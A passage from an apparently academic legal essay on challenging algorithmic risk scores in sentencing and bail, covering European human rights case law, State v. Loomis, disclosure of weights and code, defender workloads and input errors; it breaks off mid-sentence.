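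Two other rulings are relevant to tools that write a court's reasons. In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), judges who had not taken part in the trial wrote the reasons for the verdicts and sentences, and the Court found a violation. In *Iancu v. Romania* (2021), an assistant judge who had attended the hearings and deliberations drafted the judgment, and the Court found no violation. Help with drafting is therefore acceptable in some circumstances. A program that drafts the whole judgment, as Taiwan's does, has heard none of the evidence, like the judges who wrote the reasons in the Slovenian case. However, the judge who did hear the evidence can read and change the program's draft before giving judgment. If the judge signed the draft without reading it, the comparison with the Slovenian case would count against the judge.

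Article 13 requires a remedy that works in practice as well as in law. Lasagni and Contissa explain that it must either stop a breach from continuing or respond adequately to one that has already happened. The time it takes and whether the person can actually use it are also relevant. For decisions that impose punishment, European case law also requires review by at least one body that can rule on both facts and law. An appeal court that could only consider whether the sentence was within the legal range could not correct the mistaken bail entry. However, since an adequate response to a past breach can be enough, Article 13 alone doesn't oblige courts to hear the challenge before they decide.

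These rulings also do not require a judge to record a provisional view. Recording one could even raise a problem under Article 6, which requires an impartial court. Peluso Lopes writes that impartiality requires, among other things, that the judge do nothing to indicate a prior position on the matter to be decided. A defendant might argue that a judge who has already written "eighteen months of supervision" will defend that answer. The reply is that the judge writes it only after reading both sides' arguments and must explain any later change. This reply would be weaker if the judge recorded the view before the parties had filed anything.

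### Whether a late challenge can cure an early defect

The European Court of Human Rights normally asks whether the proceedings were fair as a whole, rather than treating each procedural mistake as a separate violation. Its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) traces this approach to *Ibrahim and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2016). The approach weakens the case for a fixed order of stages, because the proceedings may have been fair overall even if a defendant first sees the inputs on appeal, provided the appeal court hears the objection, corrects the record and looks at the sentence afresh.

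There are limits to how much a later stage can repair:

- An early step may weaken a person's position so much that everything after it is unfair (*Alexandru-Radu Luca v. Romania*).
- National courts must themselves assess whether later proceedings repaired a defect. If they make no such assessment, that is on its face incompatible with a fair trial (*Mehmet Zeki Çelebi v. Turkey*, 2020).
- Several defects can add up to a violation even if none would be enough alone (*Mirilashvili v. Russia*, 2008).

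*Çelebi* probably matters most for predictive tools. An appeal court that learns of a wrong input has to say whether and how the proceedings dealt with the mistake, even if the sentence looks reasonable.

A wrong fact is relatively easy to correct late, since the probation service can run the tool again. It is harder to undo a score's influence on a judge who has seen it, and a different judge may have to look at the sentence. Lasagni and Contissa argue that a court that sentences on group data, without assessing the individual, breaks a rule so basic that fairness elsewhere can hardly make up for it. They rely on *Göktepe v. Belgium* (2005), in which the Strasbourg Court found a violation after a court refused to put separate questions to the jury about each defendant's part in the aggravating circumstances. The case supports their argument if the score decides the sentence, but less strongly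 if the judge has also considered the individual's circumstances.

According to the guide, the Court does not always apply the criminal guarantees with full strictness to matters such as minor road traffic offences. A lighter version of staged review might therefore be enough for a small fine, but not for prison.

### The American comparison

American courts applying due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, have instead asked how much a sentence depends on the tool. In *Malenchik* (2010), an Indiana defendant objected that the courts had not established the scientific reliability of the scoring tools used at his sentencing. The court allowed their use because they did not completely replace the judge's discretion and other evidence supported the result. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Loomis*. Lasagni and Contissa conclude that American courts broadly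 accept these tools at sentencing as long as the decision does not rest on them alone.

Under the American approach, a judge can answer a complaint about the score by pointing to other reasons for the sentence, so the defendant has to show that the score mattered too much, which is very hard to prove. Under *Nideröst-Huber*, a European defendant can start by showing that there was no proper chance to answer the score. Other reasons for the sentence do not remove that right to comment, though they could still help the state when the Strasbourg Court considers fairness overall.

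### The case for a ban

Some critics think no procedure can make these tools fair. *Automating Injustice*, a study by the international human rights organisation Fair Trials, calls for a ban on all systems that police and courts use to predict whether a person will offend. It argues that police records show whom the police stopped and arrested, and that police across Europe disproportionately target Black people, Roma and other minorities. A tool built on these records rates the same groups as risky. The police then watch those groups more closely and record more offences among them, which appears to confirm the prediction.

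Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because postcodes, income and welfare records can stand in for it. If developers remove every stand-in, the tool may no longer be useful. Fair Trials therefore concludes that only a ban written into law would be enough.

Most of its case studies are police tools, where this feedback is easiest to see. A sentencing score doesn't send officers to a neighbourhood, but a milder form of feedback can occur in court. The PSA counts an earlier sentence to incarceration, so if a court imprisons someone because of a high score, that person starts the next case with a higher score.

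Fair Trials also objects to guilt by association. RisCanvi, a tool in the Catalan prison system, uses a family's criminal history and "criminal or antisocial friends" as inputs. This exposes a weakness in staged review. A defendant can correct a false statement about his brother's conviction, but checking the inputs does not help him if the statement is true. He would have to argue at a later stage that his brother's record should not affect his own sentence.

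The argument that biased data justifies a complete ban is less convincing. Fair Trials says only that it is "questionable" whether any such system could avoid discriminatory results. For other kinds of AI in criminal justice, it would accept safeguards: notice to the person affected, outputs that people can understand, written reasons and a clear way to challenge the result. Staged review offers much the same protections. The disagreement is about whether they can ever be enough for a prediction of crime. Fair Trials also concedes that it is unclear whether these tools violate the legal presumption of innocence, as opposed to the moral idea behind it.

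The Court's discrimination cases give some support to both sides. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), schools gave all children the same tests, designed with the majority population in mind, and a disproportionate number of Roma children ended up in special schools for children with mental disabilities. The families relied on statistics, and the Court found a violation because there was at least a danger that the tests were biased and that nobody had read the results with the children's circumstances in mind. One family contesting one child's marks would probably not have exposed the pattern, and a defendant contesting one score faces the same difficulty. But the Court did not rule that schools must stop testing.

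A related objection is that group statistics can never amount to justice for an individual. Lasagni and Contissa read Article 6 as requiring judges to justify a sentence by the defendant's own circumstances, although judges may look at comparable cases. This is a good reason not to let a score determine a sentence, but it does not show that scores must be excluded altogether, because every forecast relies on what other people have done. The judge in the burglary case also generalises from other offenders when treating a theft conviction as a sign of risk.

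### Human forecasts are opaque too

Courts would still make predictions if the tools were banned, because bail judges must estimate whether defendants will come back to court. Lasagni and Contissa call some human decisions "black boxes" as well. In several countries juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Judges do write reasons, but they often forecast risk from experience or intuition, and their reasons rarely let anyone check the forecast unless they merely list previous convictions. Lasagni and Contissa also cite a study of Lucas County, Ohio, where more people were released without bail after the county began using the PSA in 2015, and defendants awaiting trial committed fewer crimes. One county's experience is limited evidence, but it suggests a ban could harm defendants too.

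Peluso Lopes disagrees that biased judges and biased machines are equally troubling. People who must justify a decision often adjust their thinking to fit the reasons they can defend, but a tool does not. A faulty system can also repeat its mistake on a huge scale. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 900 people who ran local branches, relying on false figures from its Horizon accounting software.

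The law accepts some unexplained decisions from juries, but that doesn't show that courts should add more. Juries also have a democratic legitimacy that Lasagni and Contissa accept is hard to give to an algorithm. The case for a ban seems strongest for tools that score people's families and friends, or that nobody can explain. It is weaker for a short form based on the person's own record, because the realistic alternative is a judge's unrecorded guess from the same facts.

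### Whether a hearing makes a decision seem fairer

Psychologists have long found that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they had a chance to speak. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether this also holds when an algorithm decides. In September 2020, 1,710 American adults each read one story in which a man was refused a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning anyone could trace how much each factor counted and see how changing one would affect the result. Participants rated how fair the procedure was on a scale from 1 to 7.

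A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and 5,086 people.

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision instead of one that is not | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, the gains from a hearing and an interpretable decision add up to 0.582, almost exactly the 0.578 that participants deducted for an algorithm. Chen and colleagues also compared the groups directly and found that an algorithm that provided both scored about as well as a human who provided neither. A hearing helped the human and the algorithm by similar amounts, so participants did not regard speaking to a machine as pointless.

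The researchers also examined why participants preferred humans. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, while the feeling that John had a voice accounted for only 2.0%. These shares are less certain than the main results because they depend on statistical assumptions that the experiment could not test.

The evidence for staged review is encouraging but indirect. The participants were members of the public, not defendants, and they were reading about a stranger. In the story, the algorithm replaced the judge instead of advising one, and the hearing offered a general chance to speak rather than a chance to contest a score. The closest match is the interpretable decision, which resembles a score from a points-based form, but even there the gain was only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

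Ratings like these measure whether a procedure looks fair, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a cynical designer could exploit this by holding long hearings that never change the result. The judge's duty to answer decisive arguments gives some protection, because an appeal court can check whether the judge dealt with what the defendant said.

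## What must be disclosed, and who is able to use it

Disclosure helps defendants only if their lawyers have the time and expertise to use it. Most of the legal argument so far has been about secrecy, but lack of time and expertise may stop just as many challenges.

### What each kind of disclosure lets a party do

A court can disclose a tool piece by piece, and each piece supports a different kind of challenge. This table shows how each piece applies to the invented burglary case, ordered roughly by how much it helps one defendant whose lawyer has little time.

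| What the defence receives | What it can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the court will use a tool | Ask for the rest | Any specific objection |
| The inputs | Find the outdated bail entry | Whether that error changed the result |
| The power to rerun the tool with changed inputs | See the band fall from high to medium once the bail entry is gone | Whether the stated reconviction rates are true |
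| The weights | Work out the same change on paper, and object that youth counts for too much | Whether the stated reconviction rates are true |
| The validation data | Show that the local rate is 23%, where the tool states 30% | Mistakes in the defendant's own record |
| The source code | Check that the program follows the published rules | Whether staff entered the right facts |

The order of disclosure depends on the tool. Anyone who has the weights for a points-based form can recalculate a score by hand. A random forest has no short list of weights to disclose, so rerunning it may be the only test a lawyer can do. Source code comes last because usually only an expert can read it.

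Rules should require notice that a tool is being used, because nobody can ask about a tool they have never heard of, and long use can make a tool look proven. According to Techdirt's *AI Isn't Making The Criminal Justice System Any Smarter* (2019), courts in Washington, DC, had used one in sentencing juveniles for 14 years before anyone challenged it. When defence lawyers looked into it, they found nothing that explained the courts' confidence.

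In Kansas, John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and staff assessed him with a risk questionnaire called the LSI-R. He asked for the results but received only a cover page with summary scores, without the questions, his answers or the points for each. A judge then sentenced him to closely supervised probation. The Kansas Court of Appeals threw out the sentence because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of information he had never seen, as Villasenor and Foggo recount in Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*.

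Rerunning a tool can also reveal its weights. Suppose a defence expert could raise one of the five components in Northpointe's violence formula by one unit, leave the others alone and read the new raw score. Apart from the sign, the change would equal that component's secret weight:

score(x₁ + 1, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) − score(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = ± w₁

One run with the true values and five runs that each change one value would recover the whole formula. Recovering it would be harder in practice, because COMPAS reports deciles, which hide small changes, and because the expert could change only individual answers, not whole components. Still, a company that wants to keep its weights secret has a reason to ask the court to limit the number of runs.

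### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on a secret formula is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. They believed he drove the car during the shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which lets a Wisconsin judge consider them at sentencing.

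The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that put Loomis at high risk on all three of its scales. It also included the corrections department's instruction that risk scores are not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools, and told him he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

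Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

Loomis then argued on appeal that the score had violated his right to due process in three ways.

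| Loomis's complaint | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The secret formula kept him from checking that the information behind his sentence was accurate | He could check the 21 questions and answers printed in the report, and he had the same copy as the judge |
| A score drawn from group data denied him an individual sentence | The judge could weigh the score with other factors and disagree with it |
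| COMPAS took his sex into account | This makes forecasts more accurate, and Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it |

The answer on accuracy covers the inputs but not the weights. The printed list recorded twelve arrests. Loomis could have said that there were only ten, but he could not find out how much difference two arrests made. Together with the Kansas ruling, this suggests that American judges protect access to inputs more readily than access to weights, though two state cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

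The dispute about sex shows most clearly how secrecy hindered the parties. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the tool scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of their own sex. The parties could not establish which method COMPAS used. The court upheld the use of sex either way. Loomis had not claimed that it denied him equal protection of the law, so the court did not decide that question.

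The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. However, the court listed diverting low-risk people from prison among the proper uses of COMPAS, and it is hard to see how a judge could do that without letting the score affect who goes to prison.

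Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now state these limits and five warnings:

- The developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
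- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developer designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to change, for instance once someone completed a Wisconsin validation study.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also wrote that her own court understood little about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

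### Why the warnings may not help

A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges properly sceptical. The warning about race mentions "questions" without naming a study or giving the size of the problem. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputes this finding. A judge who learns only that questions exist cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. The comment also notes that judges face outside pressure to use these tools, since several states require them and professional bodies endorse them. It favours excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until there are more studies.

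Villasenor and Foggo, in a Brookings commentary, find a paradox in the court's reasoning. A secret score has no effect if a judge may use it only where the sentence would be the same without it, but if the score might change the sentence, the due process complaint needs an answer.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history. The sentencing judge had already weighed Loomis's history, so the score partly repeated it. This weakens one possible defense of the court's ruling, that corroboration has some value even when it changes nothing because it makes the judge more confident.

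The judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score also came after Loomis had challenged the sentence. A view the judge recorded before seeing the score would have been better evidence. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### When source code is not enough

Demands for transparency often focus on source code, but two European disputes outside criminal law show why a person may not find the answer to their question in the code. French students apply to university through a national platform, Parcoursup, whose code the state published in 2018. Admissions panels at each institution rank the applicants, and the national code does not show how they do it. A students' union, UNEF, wanted the panels' criteria and weights made public, and its case led to the Conseil constitutionnel's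 *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020).

France's constitutional court held that each institution must account for the criteria it used and state whether it used algorithms, according to AFP's *Parcoursup* (2020). It did not require full disclosure. In answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the government said that admissions panels may still withhold some documents. Another Assemblée nationale document records that the higher education ministry welcomed a later ruling on the algorithms and their source code as a balanced compromise between transparency and the secrecy of the panels' deliberations.

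A plain list of criteria is probably more useful to a rejected student than the national platform's code. But an account of how a panel has already ranked people comes too late for anyone who wants to object beforehand. In a criminal court, an account given after the decision would help with an appeal but not with the early challenge that staged review requires.

In Italy, the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to schools. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while colleagues with weaker claims got the posts they wanted. In 2017, an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a union the program's source code. Italy's highest administrative court held in decision no. 2270 of 2019 that people must be able to learn how such a program sets its priorities and which data it uses, and that the technical formula must come with an explanation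 translating it into the legal rule behind it.

The burglary case shows why code needs to be translated into legal terms. A line of code might add one point if a database field called "bail" contains "yes", and a programmer would see nothing wrong with it. In legal terms, the rule is "add a point if the database listed the person as on bail when staff last updated it". A defence lawyer would object to that at once, because the form is supposed to count bail at the time of the offence.

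Nothing else can fully replace the code for checking whether the software departs from its own manual. But a published formula can still be wrong, as a faulty Dutch risk tool showed.

### Trade secrets

Sonia Katyal writes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Companies fear that competitors would copy a published formula. This commercial interest is real. The PSA's weights are published, but the foundation that owns the PSA does not depend on selling it. A court must decide whether a company's interest justifies keeping the formula from one defendant's lawyer, who is not a competitor.

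The protective orders that Villasenor and Foggo favour would protect the company and still help the client. But a lawyer who finds a fault under such an order may be unable to warn other defence lawyers, who would have to find it again themselves. An independent expert appointed by the court could avoid some of this duplication by examining the tool once and publishing the findings without the formula, though the defence would then have to trust the expert's choice of tests.

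Even when a judge orders disclosure, the defence may not receive it. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence about forensic software, such as facial recognition and programs that analyse mixed DNA samples. Several said that when a judge allowed them to examine a program thoroughly, the prosecutors or the company withdrew the evidence. That helps the client, but nobody tests the software, and the next defendant has to start again. A probation service could likewise withdraw a risk score when a judge orders disclosure.

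The best time to deal with secrecy is before a public authority buys the tool. Chicago Policy Review's *Should a Computer Decide Your Sentence?* draws on work by the legal scholar Andrea Nishi, who warned in 2019 about bias and lack of transparency in privately developed sentencing tools. A corrections department has leverage that no defendant has, because it can refuse to sign a contract. It could insist that the vendor disclose the weights and validation data and let the defence rerun the tool. Wisconsin's department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012. Four years later, the state's highest court had to rule on the tool's formula, which none of the justices had seen.

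Katyal would also protect employees who reveal faults in their company's software. Whistleblowers could expose problems that no single defendant would know to look for, but a court cannot rely on one coming forward.

### Counterfactual explanations and tools built for challenge

A company may be able to explain a result without revealing its formula. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. If f is the tool and x the defendant's true inputs, it is the set of inputs x′ that

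minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of the change.

After the correction to his bail record, the burglar has 4 points and is in the medium band. He would need 2 fewer points to reach the low band, and being 25 instead of 23 would be enough by itself. Otherwise, he would need to have neither the earlier conviction nor the breach of a court order. If d counts changed facts, the explanation is therefore "If you were 25, your risk would be low."

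If the defendant were two years older, his stated risk would be 15% instead of 30%. He cannot change his age, but his lawyer can still use this fact. She is arguing that his youth makes him less to blame, so she can ask the judge not to let it also lengthen his sentence by raising his score.

The result depends on how d defines the smallest change, so whoever defines d also decides what the defendant finds out. Many designers would rule out changes to age, reasoning that advice to be older is useless. The explanation would then mention only the conviction and the breach, and the lawyer would never learn how much the defendant's youth counted.

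Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that explanations are not enough, because the organisation chooses what to explain and a person challenging a decision needs to ask their own questions. Stewart proposes a right to submit changed inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without access to the model itself. The proposal is mainly for decisions by private companies, such as refusals of credit, but it would also suit the period before sentencing.

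Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, including some in criminal justice. In the cases that had ended, people with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, those with partial access won 56 of 58, and those with full access won 45 of 51. All six losses with full access were claims against online platforms, which American law shields from liability.

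These figures cannot show how much access would help a typical defendant. People with strong cases may be more likely to obtain access, as Stewart acknowledges, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are likely to win more often anyway.

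Some questions about a tool can be answered only if the developer planned for them. Metikoš points out that developers decide which facts about a person become data, and that these choices reflect assumptions a litigant could dispute. If nobody recorded why a form has a separate category for people under 25, no later explanation can recover the reason. A tool built to be challenged would record such choices, link each input to its source document, save every version and let the parties rerun it.

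Metikoš notes that other people's rights and concerns about a system's integrity can limit how fully a predictive tool is explained. A defendant who knows that hostile views about the police raise his score can give a different answer in the interview, but he cannot change his number of past convictions. That risk is a good reason to avoid questions about attitudes, but a weaker reason to hide how a tool uses criminal records.

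### Who can use what a court discloses

American public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, so they would have to bring many of these challenges. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county-based offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer each year. Even at that maximum, a lawyer working 2,000 hours a year has about five hours for each misdemeanour or thirteen for each felony. In New Orleans, some defenders had more than 19,000 misdemeanour cases a year, which left about seven minutes per client.

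The defenders interviewed were short of expert help as well as time. They relied on experts to tell them what to request, find possible flaws and explain these to judges and jurors, who tended to accept the software uncritically. But experts with the right knowledge were hard to find, and offices had little money to hire them. A lawyer without an expert may be stuck before disclosure begins because she does not know what to ask for. Forensic software is usually more complicated than a points-based risk form, so the lack of experts probably matters less for the PSA than for COMPAS or a random forest.

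Defenders given a useful tool may also leave it unused. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted sentences. One of the researchers, Megan Stevenson, had been working on a similar idea for at least a decade. A letter in Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) describes a plan to find a public defender's office and randomly choose which lawyers would get a prediction tool first. Stevenson and a colleague hoped the tool would help lawyers judge when to accept a plea offer and when to hold out for a better one.

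The defenders in the 2026 experiment had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand, but they used it so rarely that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the benefits would justify it. Some distrusted the software because it lacked information they had about the client, even though tests showed that it still predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also discouraged them from using it.

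This evidence is limited because Abrams and colleagues offered defenders help with a task they already did by experience, and a lawyer whose client faces prison because of a high score has a stronger motive to look into it. But lawyers would still have the same heavy workloads and settled habits. A right to rerun a tool could go unused in most cases if every lawyer had to log in, learn the system and work out what to test. Staged review would be more realistic if the probation service automatically sent a one-page breakdown showing the effect of removing each input, and if one specialist team handled statistical challenges for a whole state.

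### Short hearings and guilty pleas

Bail hearings leave the least time to review and use disclosures, and about half of American counties provide no defence lawyer at this stage, according to Anwar, Bushway and Engberg in *The impact of defense counsel at bail hearings*. In their field experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, judges ordered money bail and detention less often when defendants had a public defender at the first hearing. Defendants did not miss more preliminary hearings, but arrests for theft rose in the short term. The experiment did not test challenges to a risk score, but it suggests that having any lawyer present can affect the decision, even if no one argues about source code.

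However, a successful challenge to the score may not change the judge's mind. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive measures. The judges faced heavy caseloads, public scrutiny and a duty to impose the least restrictive conditions. If a judge cites a score to defend a decision made on other grounds, correcting the score removes that justification but doesn't address those grounds.

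The full six stages will not fit into a hearing that lasts a few minutes, but a shorter version might. The PSA uses only nine factors, so a lawyer who has the list and can talk to her client could check most of them quickly. A fuller review could follow within days. The court would have to decide where the defendant waits until then. If he stays in jail until the disclosure is complete, a procedure meant to protect him will have lengthened his detention.

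The overwhelming majority of American defendants plead guilty, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *State v. Loomis* comment notes. In these cases the facts haven't been tested at trial, and the judge gets most of what they know about the case from the presentence report. Checking the inputs before sentencing is therefore more important, and may be the defendant's only chance to correct them.

But the score may have influenced the case earlier, while the lawyers were negotiating. Criminal Legal News describes a juvenile, known as "D", whose prosecutors agreed in 2017 to a plea deal with probation. Before the court had accepted the deal, a risk tool rated him high-risk, partly because he lived in government-subsidised housing and had "negative attitudes toward police". The prosecutors then withdrew from the deal and asked for detention. Sealing the score until the judge had formed a view would not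 have helped him, because it was the prosecutors who acted on it. To cover such cases, the duty to disclose would have to apply whenever a prosecutor uses a score in plea negotiations.

A bail score can also influence a plea, because people in jail may plead guilty to get out. The research network J-PAL reports that people in a pilot programme who got a lawyer soon after arrest were 23 percentage points less likely to plead guilty, against a baseline of 32%. This may be because earlier release reduced the pressure to accept a deal. The programme was small and did not assign people at random, so the true effect could be much smaller. But if earlier release does explain the drop, a wrong input to the score at a ten-minute bail hearing could keep someone in jail and lead them to plead guilty, ending the case before anyone has checked the inputs.

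## Challenging the inputs

An input challenge is an objection to something that staff entered into the tool for one defendant, such as a wrong date or an unfair answer on a form. It does not dispute the tool's weights or statistics. If the input is a false record, a single document is sometimes enough to prove the error, like the court order showing that the burglar's bail had ended. Other kinds of faulty input each need different evidence.

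| What went wrong | Example | Evidence that settles it | Who should have to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is false | A database shows bail that has ended | The original court document | The authority using the tool |
| The record is right, but staff coded it wrongly | A hearing missed while in jail counts as a failure to appear | The scoring manual, read beside the record | The authority |
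| The item needs an assessor's judgment | "Notable disciplinary issues" | The assessor's reasons, and a second assessor who has not seen the first answer | The authority |
| A fact is missing | The form omits an earlier conviction | A certified copy of the record | Whoever wants to add the fact |
| The fact is true, but the law forbids its use | A court has ordered a disciplinary finding expunged | The court's order, and a rerun without the finding | The authority, once the defendant produces the order |

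The last column is a proposal, not settled law. It usually places the burden on the authority because the authority keeps the records, employs the assessor and can rerun the tool.

### Records, codes and missing facts

When a party disputes a record, the court should check it against the source it was copied from. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) reports that Bulgarian courts already do this with transcripts of secretly recorded conversations. If the accused disputes a transcript, the court must obtain the original recording, let the parties listen and compare the two. If they differ, it appoints an expert. Courts should treat a disputed database entry the same way, because it is also someone's summary of an earlier document.

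Coding disputes are harder, since both sides may agree on what happened. In *Amaker v. Schiraldi* (2d Cir. 2020), a New York prisoner objected to how COMPAS recorded a manslaughter case from when he was 15. The form asked about arrests "as an adult," and staff had entered one. The federal appeals court found no mistake, because New York had prosecuted him in the adult system and the corrections department read the question as covering such cases.

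That answers the legal question but not the statistical one. A forecast depends on staff coding each item as the developers did when they built the tool. If the developers counted only arrests at 18 or over, Amaker's entry put him in the wrong group, however New York law defines an adult case. The scoring manual should therefore settle a coding dispute, and if it is unclear, the developer should have to explain how it coded such cases in the original data.

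Staff can add a missing fact, such as an omitted conviction, and run the tool again if the form has a field for it. The form has no field for the burglar's apprenticeship, so his lawyer has to raise it in her own analysis.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him over an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. A court convicted him of second-degree murder. When the New York parole board considered his release in July 2016, he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, according to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). The board denied him parole, partly out of concern over his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

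New York's form included the official disciplinary record, but in question 19 the evaluator also had to say whether the person appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could not see the weights, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 out of 10 after staff reassessed him and changed only that answer to "no".

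Rodríguez complained, and in September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator wrote that the answer should be changed before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and this time it granted him parole.

According to another account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. The two accounts differ on how far he got, but in both the score stayed wrong. His comparison was good evidence that question 19 mattered, but it showed the effect on another man's score. Rerunning his own form with "no" for that question would have shown the effect on his own.

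Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, conclude from the case that the scoring must be transparent as well as the inputs. Transparency would have helped, but the coordinator had already accepted that the answer was wrong, so Rodríguez also needed a named person with a deadline for rerunning the form. It is uncertain whether a correction would have freed him sooner, since the second board released him despite the uncorrected score.

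A corrected score must also replace the old one. In Catalan prisons, evaluation teams can lower a computed RisCanvi score if they give reasons. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of prosecutors opposing parole by quoting the original high scores. The sealed file in staged review should therefore contain only the latest output, and earlier versions should be stored separately for an appeal.

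### Who has to prove what

Under Kansas law, the judge could give John Walls the stricter form of probation only if the LSI-R rated him at least a moderate risk, but Walls received only the cover page of his assessment. His lawyer argued that he had no drug or alcohol problem and only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record. These facts cast doubt on the "high risk" label, but without the answers in the assessment, nobody could tell which entry was wrong.

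In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the defence was entitled to see the full form because it was part of the presentence report. The trial judge had refused to release it, reasoning that the law covered "diagnostic" reports, which only medical staff could produce. A later printing of the statute (Kansas Legislature, *Availability of reports to counsel; exception*, 2023) also requires reasonable time for review and lets lawyers keep copies.

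The constitutional part of the ruling is more useful on the burden of proof. Due process requires a sentencing court to make sure its information is reliable and accurate, and to give the defendant an effective opportunity to rebut it. The court must check the information even if the defendant says nothing. But the decision is unpublished, which limits its authority, and it did not cover proprietary material because Walls had not asked for any.

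Amaker had much less success. He also complained that COMPAS had counted five serious infractions that a court had ordered expunged. The form listed no serious infractions in the past two years and gave no information about earlier ones. The Second Circuit called his claim "entirely speculative", noting that his other infractions, sixteen of them in the most serious class, might have been enough for a high score. But because the formula was secret, he could hardly have offered more than speculation. The case does not establish who bears the burden at sentencing, because it was a prisoner's civil lawsuit, in which he had to state a plausible claim himself, and the court left open whether he had any constitutional right to an accurate file.

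New York courts have used a less demanding test when the mistake is clear. In a parole case published by FindLaw, an appeals unit had written that COMPAS rated a man "high" for history of violence and risk of absconding, when both ratings were "medium". The court required a new review because the error may have affected the decision, and it did not make the man prove that it had.

Staged review already requires the authority to prove a disputed entry, so the defendant should only have to identify it and give a reason for doubting it. To save time, a clerk could score the form under seal with each version of the entry and send the dispute to the judge only if the scores differed. Staff should still correct an error that does not change the score, because the same file may be used again at a parole hearing.

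How sure the court must be is a separate choice. Suppose a defendant disputes four entries, and the judge thinks each is 60% likely to be true. If "more likely than not" is the standard, all four count in full. But if the entries are independent of each other, the chance that all four are true is only

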